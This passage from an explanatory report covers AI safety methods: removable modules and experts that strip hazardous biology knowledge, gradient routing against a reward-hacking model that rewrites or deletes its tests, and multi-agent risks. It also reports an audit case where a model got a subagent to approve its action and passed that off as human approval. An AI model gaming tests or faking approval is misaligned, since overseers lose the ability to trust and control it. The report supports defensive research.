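Roland and colleagues gave one model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 combinations. The researchers compared this method with filtering the training data when half of that data had no labels. After removal, the modular model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for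 filtering.

Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this trend continues in the largest models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. They add eight experts to each expert layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses most compared with ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers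 then remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains. These are the results for biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model:

| Version | Hazardous biology test | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| With the new experts | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Without the new experts | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Without them, after further training | 42.8% | 78.7% |

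Guessing would score 25 percent on the hazardous biology test, so most of the measured knowledge is gone. Jin and colleagues describe the loss in general knowledge as less than 3 points, but that figure compares the versions with and without the new experts. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. Across the three models they tested, 57 to 75 percent of the loss fell on biology and health subjects, which make up only 15 percent of the questions. A doctor or a biology student would therefore notice it much more than most users.

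In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts caused only part of the drop in the hazardous biology score. Removing them lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, and the RMU step lowered it further to 29.6 percent. When the researchers put the experts back after that step, the score rose to 61.9 percent, so the experts did hold much of the knowledge.

The further training is a weaker test than it may seem. Conventional unlearning mostly failed it, with the RMU version of Qwen rising from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. However, Jin and colleagues trained their own model before removing the hazardous experts, which could therefore absorb relevant updates. A developer would prepare a model for release this way, but someone who downloads the public version would train it without those experts, so the hazardous knowledge might return faster. The training data also left out life sciences, which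 an attacker would include.

Concentrating a function in a few experts can also make a model less safe, because if someone removes or bypasses those experts, the refusals that depend on them may disappear.

### Removing a habit

Gradient routing can also remove unwanted behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and code to test it, and earned a reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the check that each number appears only once. An automatic monitor could detect the first trick but not the second.

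When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to deleting the check in about 26 percent of attempts. They then used the monitor to route the learning instead. Flagged attempts updated only a removable set of new neurons, while all other attempts updated both this set and a permanent one. The reward stayed the same, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating. It used the detectable trick in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, the model cheated in almost no attempts and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

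The undetected trick never became common, probably because a model that already cheats successfully has little to gain from a second method. It might become common if it earned more reward than the first. Attempts that the monitor does not flag update both sets of neurons, so deleting one set can also remove useful skills. Ward and colleagues often found worse performance on the intended task with this approach than with penalties.

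### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without dangerous knowledge could still use it if a user supplied it in the prompt. In a team of agents, another agent could supply it. Suppose one agent can read restricted virology papers but cannot contact outsiders, while another can contact outsiders but knows no virology. Each may be safe alone, but a shared record that both can use removes the protection. Testing the agents separately would not reveal this risk. Testing them together soon becomes impractical, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the order in which they act can also vary.

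A broadcast can also spread one agent's mistake to all the others. Suppose three agents each check a fact, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If they all trust a single broadcast that is wrong 5 percent of the time, that rises to once in 20. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that such misplaced trust is a real danger.

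*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, the agents have clashing goals, and in collusion, they cooperate in ways people do not want. The paper includes a case study of how networks of AI systems can spread falsehoods and bias. It also lists "emergent agency" as a risk factor, where a group of agents may behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has.

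For example, an online shop might use one agent to write advertisements and another to select the ones that sell best. The first agent then writes more like those. If misleading advertisements sell better, the two agents will produce more and more of them, although nobody told either agent to mislead customers. Testing each agent on its own task would miss the problem, because it comes from the feedback loop between them.

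It would also be hard to say who was responsible. The writer only made suggestions, the selector only compared sales, and the shop's owner may never have read the advertisements. Requiring a person to approve important actions gives someone clear responsibility, but only if the system can tell a person's approval from an agent's.

### An approval that no human gave

In audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a case where this safeguard failed. The model had a subagent approve its action, then used the approval as if it had come from a human. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the resulting message, and "unsafe" as it took the action. It therefore seems unlikely that the model mistook the subagent's approval for a human's.

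Dividing the work among agents gave the manager a way to get its own action approved, because a manager that writes its subagents' instructions can ask one of them to agree with it. Formally, one agent proposed the action and another approved it, but the approval was not independent.

The case is weak evidence that the model had a hidden goal of its own. Anthropic used another model to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's training and found fabricated data and overeager workarounds, but no sign of unexpected coherent goals. Even without a hidden goal, a model can defeat a safeguard by trying too hard to finish a task.

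A better approval system would specify exactly what the person is approving. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The teacher sees which student will get the quiz, when it opens and closes, and a code that identifies the exact questions. The system ties the approval to a digest of the whole proposal, a short code that changes if any detail does, so the agent cannot get approval for one quiz and publish another.

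Requiring approval of an exact proposal would not have been enough in the Opus case, because a subagent can give that approval too. The software that carries out the action also has to verify that a person gave the approval, through a channel that no agent can write to.

### One coordinator or many equals

A central coordinator is easier to supervise than a group of equals. It assigns the work, so its records show which agent was responsible for what, and people can halt all the work by stopping it and its subagents. When many agents message each other directly, a supervisor may have far too much to read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, sent an average of more than eight messages a second.

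But a coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it misunderstands the task, or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, it can pass the error to every subagent. It also strongly influences what its human supervisor learns. Adding an AI overseer helps only if the overseer can withstand the agents it watches. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a case study of agents that attacked their overseers unprompted.

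In a decentralised group, a faulty agent has less power over the others, and any of them can challenge it. This protection is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, because they are likely to make similar mistakes. A decentralised group is also harder to stop, because halting one agent leaves the rest running.

For most tasks, easier supervision seems worth the risk of relying on one coordinator, as long as the coordinator cannot grant itself permissions. For example, it could divide a purchasing task among its subagents, while the payment software releases money only with a person's signature. A compromised coordinator could then waste the team's time or recommend a bad purchase, but it could not pay for one without that signature.
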